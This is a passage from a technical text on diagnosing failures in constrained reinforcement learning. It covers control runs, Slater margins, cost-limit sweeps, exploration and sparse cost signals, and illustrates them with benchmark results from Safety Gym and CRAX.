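Poorly chosen general training settings can also make a run's results fall short of what is attainable. On the easiest Reacher Reach task, Tomilin and colleagues doubled the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the network. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 38.0 to 82.3, and its cost fell slightly. Each control run should therefore get about as much tuning as the run it is meant to explain.

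### Taking the hazards away

An agent trained without the constraint still detects the hazards through its sensors, and some of them block its path. Safety Gym's nine Level 0 environments let researchers debug the task without hazards. The difference between ignoring hazards and removing them depends on the type of hazard. A robot that ignores costs can drive straight through Safety Gym's hazard circles because they have no physical substance. But pillars are rigid, vases move when hit, and small moving objects called gremlins can run into the robot.

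If an agent trained without a constraint learns on the empty floor but fails among the hazards, the hazards are causing the trouble, either as obstacles or as extra sensor readings that the network has to interpret. If it fails in both settings, the likely causes are the task reward, the robot's body or the learning algorithm. If it succeeds in both, the trouble starts when cost is added to the objective. Success only among the hazards would be odd, and probably indicates a programming error or an unlucky seed.

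This control would help explain PPO's rewards on Point Goal, which fall from 36.6 at Level 1 to 30.0 and 25.7 at the higher levels, although PPO ignores costs. The higher levels add solid obstacles and also shrink the goals, and either change could account for the drop. Training on Level 3 with its small goals but no obstacles would separate the two effects. The robot should keep its hazard sensors in this run, even though they would have nothing to detect, so that the network has the same inputs.

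Success on an empty floor doesn't show whether the crowded floor has a safe route. Also, some constraints don't involve objects. Humanoid Velocity limits the robot's speed and Spider Lift limits which feet may touch the ground, so there is nothing to remove, and the unconstrained run has to serve both purposes.

### Training on cost alone

To find out whether any policy can meet the limit, the researcher can drop the task reward and train the agent only to reduce cost. If the resulting policy's estimated expected cost is below d, the limit is feasible, subject to sampling error. If the cost stays above d, either no feasible policy exists or the training failed to find one. It is worth testing a few simple hand-written policies first, such as standing still, because a few minutes of testing may show that one of them meets the limit.

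Ordinary constrained runs are a poor way to find the lowest possible cost, because most of them stop reducing cost once they are below the limit. At Level 3 of Point Push, the lowest mean cost among the eight methods in CRAX was 24.3. The method that achieved it had a target of 25, so the lowest possible cost may be well below 24.3.

Such runs can still prove that a limit is feasible. In the main results of Tomilin and colleagues, at least one method finished with a mean cost below 25 on every task at every level. An infeasible limit therefore can't explain the final violations in those results, except perhaps on the harder versions of Point Push, where the mean cost was so close to 25 that the difference could be noise.

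The runs closest to a cost-only run in their experiments used extreme settings of Sauté, which penalises the agent for exhausting its safety budget. On the easiest Point Goal task, one setting reduced the cost to 0.2, with a reward of −0.6, so an agent can stay well below the limit of 25 on that task. On Reacher Reach, raising the penalty from 1 to 20 produced a cost of 7.9 and a reward of −135.3. But in the ten-seed results, Sauté's default settings gave a cost of 6.2 and a reward of 176.6 on the same task, so the agent under the severe penalty lost all its reward without reaching the lowest cost.

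Cost-only training can also reward the wrong behaviour when episodes end early. In CRAX, an episode with a walking robot ends when its body leaves a permitted range of heights. A robot that falls over stops incurring costs, so an agent trained only on cost may learn to fall immediately. Walker Pathway prevents this by adding a cost for falling. The cost formula for Spider Lift counts only the restricted feet that touch the floor, so it has no separate cost for falling. Comparing episode lengths and cost per step shows whether a total cost is low because episodes ended early.

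### The Slater margin

A limit can be feasible and still leave very little room. The Slater margin measures that room as the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy:

ρ = d − min over π of J_c(π).

The name comes from the Slater condition in optimisation theory, which requires at least one policy to keep its cost strictly below the limit, so that ρ > 0. If the safest policy on a floor has a cost of 5, a limit of 25 leaves a margin of 20 and a limit of 6 leaves a margin of 1. A limit of d = 5 is only just feasible, and no policy can meet a lower one. A cost-only run gives a lower bound on ρ, since a safer policy than the one it finds may exist.

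A small margin can require a large multiplier. Let R* be the reward of the best feasible policy and λ* the multiplier that makes this policy optimal. At λ*, no policy can score higher than R* on J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − d). The safest policy, with reward R_safe, has a cost ρ below the limit, so its score is R_safe + λ*ρ. This score is at most R*, which gives

λ* ≤ (R* − R_safe) / ρ.

If the best feasible policy earns 100 more reward than the safest one, λ* is at most 5 with a margin of 20, but could be as high as 100 with a margin of 1. A multiplier that grows in small steps takes longer to reach a large λ*, and a capped multiplier may never reach it. The SAC-Lagrangian implementation in CRAX caps the multiplier at 2.

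Small margins also make it harder to explore without breaking the limit. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse algorithms that keep every policy they run within the limit, in problems with finite numbers of states and actions. The algorithm starts with one policy that it knows to be safe. Before each episode it also has a new candidate policy and a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost, C_pess, which is roughly the highest cost still compatible with the data. If C_pess exceeds d, the algorithm runs the known safe policy with probability

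ψ = (C_pess − d) / (C_pess − C_safe),

and the candidate otherwise. The average cost of this lottery is exactly d, even if the pessimistic estimate is right.

Suppose that C_pess = 45 and d = 25. If the known safe policy has a cost of 5, ψ is 20/40, so the algorithm tries the candidate in half of the episodes. If the known safe policy has a cost of 23, ψ is 2/22, so the algorithm tries the candidate in only one episode out of eleven and runs the known safe policy in the other ten.

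Li and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best safe one. The bound contains a term that scales with 1/(ρ²√T), where ρ is the margin of the known safe policy and T is the number of training episodes. Halving the margin makes this term four times as large, and bringing it back down takes sixteen times as many episodes because the term shrinks only with the square root of T.

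Their algorithm can also start without knowing the cost of its safe policy, by running that policy repeatedly until the measured average is clearly below the limit. This takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ρ², because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes and has to become smaller than the margin. For a robot whose episode costs have a standard deviation of 75, like the one in the previous section, reducing the standard error to half the margin takes about 56 episodes if the margin is 20, and 5,625 if it is 2.

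If no safe policy is known at the start, the algorithm first ignores reward and learns only to reduce cost, much like the cost-only control run. It may break the limit during this phase. It keeps a running total of the room left under the limit, and this total grows by roughly the margin, ρ, per episode. The phase ends once the total clearly exceeds the error from learning and noise, which after t episodes is about K√t, where K is a constant that depends on the size of the problem. Since ρt overtakes K√t at t = K²/ρ², halving the margin makes the phase about four times as long.

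These results are upper bounds on the number of episodes the algorithms need, and they don't prove that other algorithms need as many. The methods in CRAX and Safety Gym use neural networks and may break the limit while they train, so we can't assume the factor of sixteen applies to them. The statistical part of the argument applies more generally, because any learner with noisy costs needs more data to tell 23 from 25 than to tell 5 from 25.

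### Sweeping the limit

The remaining control repeats the constrained run with several values of d. Let R*(d) be the best reward attainable within a limit of d. It can't fall when d rises, because a policy that meets a limit of 15 also meets a limit of 25. Its slope also can't increase. To see why, take the best policies for limits of 15 and 35 and toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between them. The average cost is at most 25 and the average reward is halfway between the two, so

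R*(25) ≥ ½ R*(15) + ½ R*(35).

Rearranging this gives R*(25) − R*(15) ≥ R*(35) − R*(25). Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowers the optimal reward by at least as much as loosening it to 35 raises it. Tomilin and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained PPO-Lagrangian at the same three limits. Any learner close to the optimum would show it, so the result reflects the problem more than the algorithm.

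A sweep can also show that training fell short. Suppose the rewards at limits of 15, 25 and 35 are 10, 12 and 30. Tossing a coin to choose between the first and last policies would earn an average reward of 20 at an average cost of at most 25, so the run at 25 fell at least 8 points short of the attainable reward. If reward stays flat as the limit rises, either the limit isn't binding in that range or the learner hasn't learned to use the extra room. The measured cost helps to distinguish these cases. If it stays well above d and doesn't change when d changes, the program may not be applying the constraint.

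On some tasks, limits of 15 to 35 cover only a small part of the range of costs. For example, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 1,153 on the easiest Humanoid Velocity task. A full sweep should extend to a limit above the unconstrained agent's cost, where the constrained method ought to match the unconstrained one.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues show a version that takes less compute because it doesn't train any constrained agents. In one of their tasks, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, under separate constraints on the cart's position, its acceleration and the speed of the pole near the top. They make the constraints gradually stricter and count how often a learner that ignores them breaks each one. These counts show which constraint would bind and roughly how strict it has to be before it does, but not how much reward an agent would lose by obeying it.

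The coin-toss argument also works with unequal odds and with policies from different algorithms. If one policy has a cost C₁ below the limit d and another has a cost C₂ above it, using the higher-cost policy in a fraction p = (d − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁) of the episodes, and the other policy in the rest, makes the average cost exactly d. The table shows this calculation for the Level 3 results of Tomilin and colleagues, with a limit of 25. "Fixed weight" is the baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward.

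| Level 3 task | Best reward of any method within the limit | Policies in the mixture, with their costs | Share of the costlier policy | Reward of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | 4,303 | fixed weight (8.9) and PPO (36.7) | 58% | 8,196 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 903 | fixed weight (1.5) and CRPO (36.3) | 68% | 2,210 |
| Humanoid Height | 2,753 | P3O (5.4) and Sauté (35.7) | 65% | 4,795 |
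| Spider Lift | 0.1 | P3O (1.4) and Sauté (107.2) | 22% | 3.9 |

On all four tasks, the mixture earns at least 70% more than any single method did within the limit, so the limit itself doesn't explain the low rewards. The averages behind this comparison are uncertain, with intervals of about 30% on Walker Pathway even at the easiest level. The mixtures would be poor policies to deploy because they meet the limit of 25 only on average and exceed it in a large share of episodes. They are useful only as a minimum reward that a good constrained learner should reach.

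The same reasoning applies to Doggo. The hazards in Safety Gym's Goal environments don't move, so a Doggo that stands still on clear ground incurs no cost. If an unconstrained policy had a cost of 100, following it in one episode out of four and standing still in the others would meet the limit of 25 and give a quarter of that policy's return. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.0 is well below that, so the constraint alone can't explain it.

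### An undiscovered gait or an impossible one

Spider Lift is the hardest of these cases to interpret. At Level 3, the six-legged robot incurs a cost whenever any of its four outer feet touches the ground. PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO all met the limit, with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, but earned rewards of 0.0 or 0.1. Tomilin and colleagues count all five as safe on this task.

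Either no way of walking almost entirely on the two middle legs earns much reward, or a good one exists and none of the algorithms found it. The mixture in the table shows that the limit allows a reward of at least 3.9, so the five methods did worse than necessary. But the mixture walks on the forbidden feet in about a fifth of the episodes, so it isn't evidence that a good safe gait exists.

All five methods had costs below 2, against a limit of 25. A spider that falls soon after the start would fit both a cost near 1 and a reward near 0. A spider standing still on all six feet would incur a cost for four of them at every step, and one balancing on its middle legs would keep collecting the bonus for staying upright, so neither fits very well. The average episode length would show whether the spider fell early.

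Sweeping the cost limit from 140 down to 25 could show where learning breaks down. At a limit of 80, the mixture from the table would still earn about 12.7. If PPO-Lagrangian's reward had already dropped to zero at that limit, the learner would have failed well before the constraint made walking impossible. A slow decline in reward, with the cost following the limit, would suggest that the agent was giving up speed to reduce foot contacts and was running out of contacts it could remove.

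The researcher could also train the spider only to stay upright and keep its outer feet off the ground, with no reward for moving forward. If it learned this, the researcher could start the full task from that policy. A hand-designed gait that earned a reward of 10 within the limit would prove that the algorithms had missed something. More failed training runs would make it less likely that such a gait exists but couldn't rule it out.

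## When the agent does not explore enough

A constrained run can fail because the agent never tries the behaviour it needs, even when the robot can learn the task and some policy meets the limit. The algorithm learns only from the agent's own episodes. Most policies explore by adding randomness to their actions, and the randomness shrinks during training as the policy settles on whatever has worked so far. If the agent hasn't found a good safe policy by then, it probably won't.

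A constraint can limit exploration further. It may stop the agent from moving at all, or leave it dependent on a long safe route that random actions almost never complete. It may also keep the agent from visiting places where it will later encounter hazards.

### Standing still before finding the reward

Early in training, a robot is often more likely to hit a hazard than to finish its task. Suppose random actions take it into a hazard in 40% of episodes and to its goal in 1%. After 50 episodes, it has hit a hazard in about 20 of them, and there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that it has never reached the goal. In that case, moving has brought it cost and no reward, so a method that penalises cost will make it move less, and it will reach the goal even more rarely.

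A Lagrange multiplier λ does not necessarily correct this. It rises while the cost is above the limit, which is most likely at the start, when actions are random. Once the robot stands still, its cost is zero and λ falls. That removes the penalty for moving but gives the robot no reason to start, since it still hasn't seen any reward. Whether the robot recovers depends on how random its policy still is.

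*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) shows this happening in Island Navigation, a small grid world where the agent has to walk to a goal without stepping into water. Stepping into water ends the episode with a negative reward, and only reaching the goal gives a positive reward. The researchers picked one of four versions of the island at random for each episode, so the agent couldn't memorise a single sequence of moves.

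The standard agent explored at first, then began moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. It estimated low future reward everywhere, even in cells well away from the water. When its observations also included each cell's distance from the nearest water, the agent estimated low future reward only for risky cells, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

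Mani and colleagues blame primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on what a network learns later. The extra information improved both exploration and estimates of risk, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also used a fixed penalty and no cost limit, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects constrained methods.

Sparse rewards make an agent more likely to freeze. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that when reward is sparse, a network trained to screen out unsafe actions becomes so conservative that it hinders exploration and the task itself. The Safety Gym benchmark tasks give a small reward for every bit of progress, so a robot's first episodes give it some evidence that moving is worthwhile.

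### A shortcut, a detour and a million tries

An agent that keeps moving can still miss a safe route if the route requires many correct actions in a row. Suppose a robot has four actions at each step. From the start, one action takes a shortcut through a hazard, two make the robot wait, and one begins a ten-step detour. At each step of the detour, only one action is correct, and any other ends the episode with no reward. The limit on expected cost is 0.1.

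| What the robot does | Reward | Cost | Chance in a random episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| Waits, or leaves the detour early | 0 | 0 | about 3 in 4 |
| Finishes the detour | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The last figure is (1/4)^10, or about once in a million tries. In 100,000 random episodes, the robot has a 9% chance of finishing the detour at least once. Until it does, the best policy it can learn is to take the shortcut 10% of the time and wait otherwise. This policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.1, although a reward of 1 is attainable.

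With a multiplier λ, the shortcut scores 1 − λ and waiting scores 0. If λ is below 1, the robot takes the shortcut every time, so its cost exceeds the limit and λ rises. If λ is above 1, the robot always waits and λ falls. The multiplier therefore hovers around 1, where the two choices score the same, and the cost averages out near the limit, so the log would look normal. But the correct multiplier is zero, because a robot that had found the detour would lose no reward by obeying the limit.

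The control runs from the previous section don't reveal this problem either. Without the constraint, the robot takes the shortcut and gets a reward of 1. When trained on cost alone, it waits and has a cost of 0. With the hazard removed, it takes the shortcut again. When the limit d is varied between 0 and 1, the reward always equals d, the same straight line that a real conflict between reward and safety would produce. All these runs are consistent with the false conclusion that the robot has to give up 90% of the reward to be safe.

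The chance of finishing the detour by luck also drops during training, to about one in 26 million once the policy begins the detour in only 1% of episodes. A reward for getting closer to the goal may not help, because a detour often leads away from the goal at first.

A risk-averse method can fail to learn a safe route because it explores too little. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in GuardedMaze, a grid world with a short path that a guard sometimes blocks and a longer path around it. The short path earns more reward and has a lower average cost, but a risk-averse agent should avoid it because of its worst cases. WCSAC, which constrains the cost of the worst episodes, got stuck and took neither path when the guard appeared rarely enough. The paper attributes this to WCSAC overestimating the long path's cost, an error it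 could have corrected only by taking that path. The paper's own method, ORAC, explores optimistically and found the long path in the same maze.

### Hazards the agent meets only later

A policy can also satisfy its constraint because it rarely visits the places where it behaves badly. Suppose a robot goes to the far side of a floor in 1% of training episodes and spends 500 steps in hazards each time. This adds only 5 to its average cost, so training with a limit of 25 does little to correct it. If the designer later moves the targets to the far side in half of the episodes, the same behaviour adds 250.

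This can also happen within a single training run, because a robot can reach new places as it gets better at its task. Its cost may rise late in training even if the multiplier is working correctly. Tomilin and colleagues report that Point Push and Point Circle were the only easy-level tasks on which every method they tracked noticeably exceeded the limit during training. They attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

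Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns only from its own experience and gets no safety information except a signal when it has failed. Ray and colleagues make a stronger claim about standard model-free methods, which don't learn to predict what the environment will do next. They say that without a replay buffer, a store of past experience that an algorithm can train on again, these methods must continually experience unsafe events to learn about them.

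PPO has neither a model nor a replay buffer. It collects a batch of experience, updates the policy and discards the batch. For their simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Suppose a policy enters a hazard in one episode out of 100. Then 74% of its batches (0.99^30) contain no hazard entry. Every cost in such a batch is zero, so nothing in the data penalises approaching the hazard, while the reward still favours passing close to it. The cost critic also drifts towards predicting zero. Eventually a batch does contain a hazard entry, and the update moves the policy away from the hazard again.

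The agent forgets gradually, because its networks' weights retain some of what it learned from earlier accidents. Forgetting also matters less with a limit of 25, because a policy that uses its full allowance collects many hazard steps in every batch. The problem is greatest when the designer wants almost no accidents and so sets the limit close to zero.

An agent with a replay buffer can keep learning from an accident only while the accident is still in the buffer. In CRAX, the SAC-Lagrangian agent's buffer holds the latest million steps of a 500-million-step run, so an accident drops out after 0.2% of training.

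### More randomness on Reacher Reach

The usual way to make a policy explore more is to reward it for being unpredictable. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), measures this unpredictability and is highest when all actions are equally likely. With four actions, H is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. The algorithm adds H, multiplied by an entropy coefficient, to the quantity it maximises.

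Tomilin and colleagues varied this coefficient on the easiest level of Reacher Reach, the robot-arm task. They trained for 300 million steps with three seeds and changed one setting at a time. The table gives reward, then cost. The cost limit is 25.

| Method | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.005 (default) | Coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.8 / 32.0 | 38.0 / 25.6 | 117.3 / 24.3 |
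| PPOPID | 11.0 / 23.3 | 48.8 / 25.4 | 110.5 / 24.4 |
| P3O | 29.4 / 23.5 | 28.9 / 32.2 | 65.8 / 22.3 |
| FOCOPS | 22.8 / 22.1 | 112.9 / 24.3 | 111.5 / 24.3 |

With PPO-Lagrangian, raising the entropy coefficient from 0 to 0.02 increased the reward tenfold and brought the cost from well above the limit to just below it, without any change to the constraint handling. A researcher who had tested only the version without an entropy bonus might have blamed the Lagrange multiplier for both the low reward and the violation.

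The sweep doesn't isolate exploration, so it can't establish that poor exploration caused the failure. PPO also has a clip setting, which limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an action. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1, with the entropy coefficient at its default, raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38.0 to 108.7, with a cost of 24.3. Smaller updates may keep the policy random for longer, in which case the lower clip setting and the entropy bonus could both work through exploration. Alternatively, the larger updates may have been damaging the policy, and the entropy bonus may have limited the damage. Recording the policy's entropy and the positions the arm visited in each run would help decide between these explanations.

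The sweep also has no unconstrained PPO runs at the same coefficients, so we can't tell whether the bonus helped the agent cope with the constraint or just learn the task. It used only three seeds, and small samples have already proved misleading on Reacher Reach.

Raising the entropy coefficient can help one method and hurt another. On Point Push, raising it from 0 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 4.7 to 70.1 but cut that of FOCOPS from 53.5 to 29.3. Even if no coefficient in a sweep helps, the agent may still have an exploration problem, because an entropy bonus can at best keep its actions fully random, and an agent acting fully at random still needs about a million tries to finish the detour.

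### Starting with easier levels, or without the constraint

Tomilin and colleagues also tried to get around the exploration problem on the hardest level of four tasks. They note that agents trained directly on that level often fail to find a good policy, because violations are frequent and progress is rare.

The curriculum split the training steps equally between the three levels and carried the networks over from each level to the next. The transfer method trained unconstrained PPO on the hardest level for half of the steps, then used the result to initialize a constrained method. Neither used more training steps than the direct runs, so the gains can't have come from extra data.

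| Task, Level 3 | Curriculum | Transfer from unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | no improvement | no improvement |
| Reacher Reach | better for every method except PPOPID | every method except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Walker Pathway | better | better |
| Humanoid Height | better | no benefit |

On Walker Pathway, direct training produced overcautious policies that left much of the cost limit unused. Policies that started from PPO used more of it. This fits the idea that the constraint had kept the walker from learning to walk well, though a better starting point could also help the optimisation in other ways.

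Transfer may help only when the unconstrained policy is already almost safe. It helped on this level of Walker Pathway, where unconstrained PPO had a cost of 36.7 in the main results, not far above the limit of 25. It did not help on Humanoid Height, Reacher Reach or Point Goal, where the costs were 53.8, 105.6 and 192.7. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the shortcut example suggests a possible reason for it. An unconstrained robot learns the shortcut, so transfer gives the constrained method a policy that it has to unlearn and no information about the detour.

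A curriculum has a similar weakness if the easy level rewards a habit that the hard level punishes. If the first level had contained no hazard, the robot would have learned the shortcut there too. A better curriculum for this example would start with a detour of two or three steps and then lengthen it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues relied on this kind of head start in one of their experiments, where a four-legged robot had to learn to walk without falling. Because this is so difficult, they started every method from a controller that could already stand. They acknowledge that their approach will fail on very hard tasks without additional assumptions, and suggest a curriculum that begins with tasks where safety is easier to achieve.

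### Bonuses, demonstrations and learned models

An exploration bonus pays the agent for going somewhere unfamiliar. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward as

r(s, a) = r_e(s, a) + η r_i(s, a),

where r_e is the task reward, r_i is the bonus and η is a weight that can shrink over time. An entropy bonus rewards random actions, but an exploration bonus rewards new places, and on the detour this makes an enormous difference. The first correct step brings the robot to a new spot and earns a bonus, so the robot learns to repeat that step, and can then look for the second. If it always returned to the furthest point it had reached and guessed there, it would need about four tries per step, or 40 in all. A real neural network would need more, but nowhere near a million.

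Some bonuses reward the agent for reaching anything it can't predict, including random events that will never become predictable. A robot could then keep returning to an object that moves erratically, long after there is nothing left to learn about it. According to the same paper, a bonus that doesn't fade can also bias the final policy away from the best one. In a constrained problem, the agent also gets a bonus for exploring a new hazard, and a large bonus can outweigh the penalty for cost.

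A person who knows the detour can demonstrate it by driving the robot along it once, so the robot doesn't have to find it by exploring. But the algorithm has to be able to use the recording. PPO trains only on fresh experience from its own policy, so it would first need some training to imitate the demonstrator. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues has a replay buffer, which can hold data from other sources from the beginning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also describe SAVED, an earlier method that uses demonstrations but needs a function that identifies whether a state is safe. Demonstrations are less useful for learning about hazards, because a careful driver rarely has an accident that the robot could learn from.

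An agent that learns a model of its environment can practise on predicted experience, so it needs fewer real steps. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) train several networks to predict the result of each action and use their disagreement to estimate the model's error. Where the disagreement is large, their algorithm relies less on predictions and more on real data. On simulated walking robots, it matched the performance of model-free methods with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples and satisfied the constraints about as well.

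The algorithm computes costs from a known formula, so it can recognise a predicted accident without having had a real one. An agent that has to learn its costs from experience doesn't have this advantage. A model also doesn't help find a route on which it has no data, unless the algorithm sends the robot to places where the model is uncertain.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite set of models that might describe the environment and requires the policy to meet the constraint in all of them. It directs exploration through a constraint on the model's uncertainty, so it doesn't need a separate exploration bonus. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they report safe and efficient exploration in simulation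 and on a real robot.

Mani and colleagues keep the algorithm model-free and change what the agent observes. They train a network to estimate how many steps separate the agent from the next unsafe state, and add the estimate to the agent's observations, much as they added the distance from the water on the island. On four simulated tasks with five seeds, the agent learned faster and was safer during training. The network learns from accidents the agent has already had, so the method makes better use of accidents but still needs them.

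### Does more exploration mean more accidents?

When exploration is random, doing more of it often causes more accidents, which a safe method ought to prevent. In the shortcut example, a fully random robot needs about a million episodes to find the detour and takes the shortcut in a quarter of them, so it has around 262,000 accidents before finding it. The robot that settles for the shortcut 10% of the time would need 2.6 million episodes to have as many.

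The robot can explore more safely than that. If it begins the detour in every episode and acts at random only afterward, it has no accidents and finds the whole route four times as fast. With a bonus that leads it back to the furthest point it has reached, it needs only a few dozen tries. Once it has found the route, it has no reason to take the shortcut, whereas the robot that stopped exploring keeps having an accident in every tenth episode. Too little exploration can therefore cause more accidents in the long run than exploring would.

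Real robots usually don't know in advance which unfamiliar actions are harmless, and much of the research is about how to supply this knowledge. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) assume that the designer knows how the environment behaves but not how much of a resource, such as energy, each action uses. One of their examples is a robot that shares a grid with a janitor who moves at random. Their method first computes a set of strategies that keep the probability of a collision below a bound, then lets the robot explore only within that set.

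Even with a perfect model, ensuring safety takes more than a list of safe actions, because whether an action is safe can depend on the choices made in other states. In another of their examples, a pair of choices in two different states leads to a bad state with a probability of 0.36, above the bound of 0.3. Changing either choice makes the strategy safe, so neither is unsafe by itself. The number of such forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states.

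*Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule that marks each action as permitted or forbidden in the current state, and encourages high entropy among the permitted actions. The agent can then explore freely without breaking the rule, but somebody has to supply a correct rule. The rule also constrains single actions, which is different from enforcing a budget over the whole episode.

Other methods learn what is safe as they go. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires every policy the agent runs to meet the constraint even under the worst model that is still plausible. Many earlier methods first explored without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe, and then looked for one with high reward. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, does both at once by adding a bonus for actions whose outcome its model can't yet predict well.

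Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, the agent rejects it and draws another, up to 100 times. In five simulated environments, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, with equal or better reward.

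The results also support part of the objection. A stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning, and even a threshold of zero didn't prevent failures early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

Where some violations are acceptable, theory gives a limit on how fast they accumulate. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) analyses an algorithm for problems in which the cost limit itself is uncertain. The algorithm assumes the more favourable limit in order to learn faster. The bounds on total violation and total lost reward both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so running four times as many episodes roughly doubles the bound on total violation and halves the bound on the average per episode. A falling average is reassuring in a simulator, but for a robot working among people the total matters too, because early accidents cause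 harm even if later ones are rarer.

### Signs and tests

A researcher can't tell from the final reward and cost whether an agent explored enough, so the researcher also has to log where the agent went and what it achieved there. Useful records include the number of goals reached, the first successful episode, the policy's entropy and a map of visited positions. The table lists what to look for.

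| Suspected failure | Signs in the logs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops moving before it finds the reward | Movement and entropy drop early, goals are rare or absent, and cost is far below the limit | Start episodes near the goal, or switch the constraint on later |
| The agent never completes a long safe route | Cost is close to the limit, reward is low, and the map has no visits to most of the route | Start episodes partway along the route, or give the agent a demonstration |
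| The agent meets hazards only later | Cost rises when the robot reaches new areas or the targets move | Start episodes in rarely visited areas and measure the cost there |

The most direct test is to change the starting point, because this supplies the missing experience without changing the algorithm. On the detour, the researcher first places the robot one step from the end, where a random action succeeds one time in four. Once the robot has learned that step, the researcher moves the start back by one, and repeats this until the robot begins at the original start. This last stage has to use the original limit. If the robot now takes the detour every time and keeps doing so, the algorithm can handle the constraint, and it failed earlier only because the robot lacked the experience.

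If the robot learns the detour and later abandons it for the shortcut or for waiting, poor exploration isn't the whole explanation. The cause may be the cost critic, which can learn badly from rare costs, or the policy update rule. A similar test would suit Doggo, which learned to walk only when trained without a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian would start from the walking policy that PPO learned.

Switching the constraint on later in training is easier, but if it doesn't help, poor exploration could still be the problem. The delay helps an agent that froze too early, whereas an agent that missed a detour will probably spend the unconstrained phase getting better at the shortcut.

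Differences between seeds are another clue, since lucky discoveries happen in some runs and not in others. Suppose ten runs of the shortcut example each include 100,000 fully random episodes. There is a 61% chance that at least one run finishes the detour. If one run learned from finishing it and earned 1 while the other nine earned 0.1, the average would be 0.19, which looks as if every run failed. The successful run would prove that the limit allows a reward of 1, and its saved policy could serve as the demonstration for the next test.

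## When the safety signal is sparse or late

An agent can explore a whole floor and still learn little about its hazards if the cost is a binary signal that is almost always zero. A cost can also arrive so late that the algorithm barely connects it with the action that caused it. In both cases, the cost critic, the network that predicts future cost, learns from poor data, and its predictions tend to be too low.

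Sparse costs, like forgetting, matter mainly when the limit is close to zero. If a robot's cost in a Safety Gym task is several times the limit of 25, sparsity is an unlikely explanation, because the training batches contain many costly steps. Sparsity is probably a factor when a single accident, such as a collision or a fall, is serious and the designer allows almost none.

### Thirty episodes and no accident

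Suppose a robot has an accident in one episode out of 1,000, and each accident has a cost of 1. The designer allows half as many accidents, so the cost limit d is 0.0005. With batches of 30 episodes, 97% of batches (0.999^30) contain no accident. Their measured cost is 0, so the Lagrange multiplier λ falls, although the policy's true cost is twice the limit. In a batch with one accident, the measured cost is 1/30, and λ rises about 66 times as much as it falls in an empty batch.

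On average λ moves in the right direction, but a training run may be too short for its updates to average out. At one accident per 1,000 episodes, a run of 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, has about ten accidents. Measuring the accident rate to within about 10% takes around 100 accidents, or 100,000 episodes, because the relative error of a count is about one over its square root.

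The policy update has the same problem, since a batch without accidents gives it no new information about cost. When a batch does contain an accident, all of that information comes from one episode, and the update can attribute the accident to any of the episode's 1,000 actions, most of which were harmless. Batches of 3,000 episodes would contain at least one accident 95% of the time, but every update would need 100 times as much experience.

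### Blame that fades with distance

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Suppose a robot skips a recharge, and 500 steps later its battery runs out inside a hazard, at a cost of 1. Skipping the recharge adds 0.007 to the predicted cost, and noise in the critic's estimates can easily be larger than that. The robot may learn to change its last few steps before the hazard, when the battery is nearly empty and no action will help.

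Many PPO programs further weaken the direct link between an action and a late cost. They estimate an action's advantage by summing the critic's prediction errors from that step onward, multiplying the weight at each step by γ and by a second factor, often 0.95. With γ = 0.99, a cost 50 steps after the action has a direct weight of about 5%, compared with 61% under discounting alone. The rest of the cost's effect on the estimate has to come through the critic's predictions, which works only if the critic already rates the states in between as dangerous.

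Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight of a cost 500 steps away from 0.7% to 61%. But the critic then has to predict costs over about 1,000 steps instead of 100, and its targets include many more random events.

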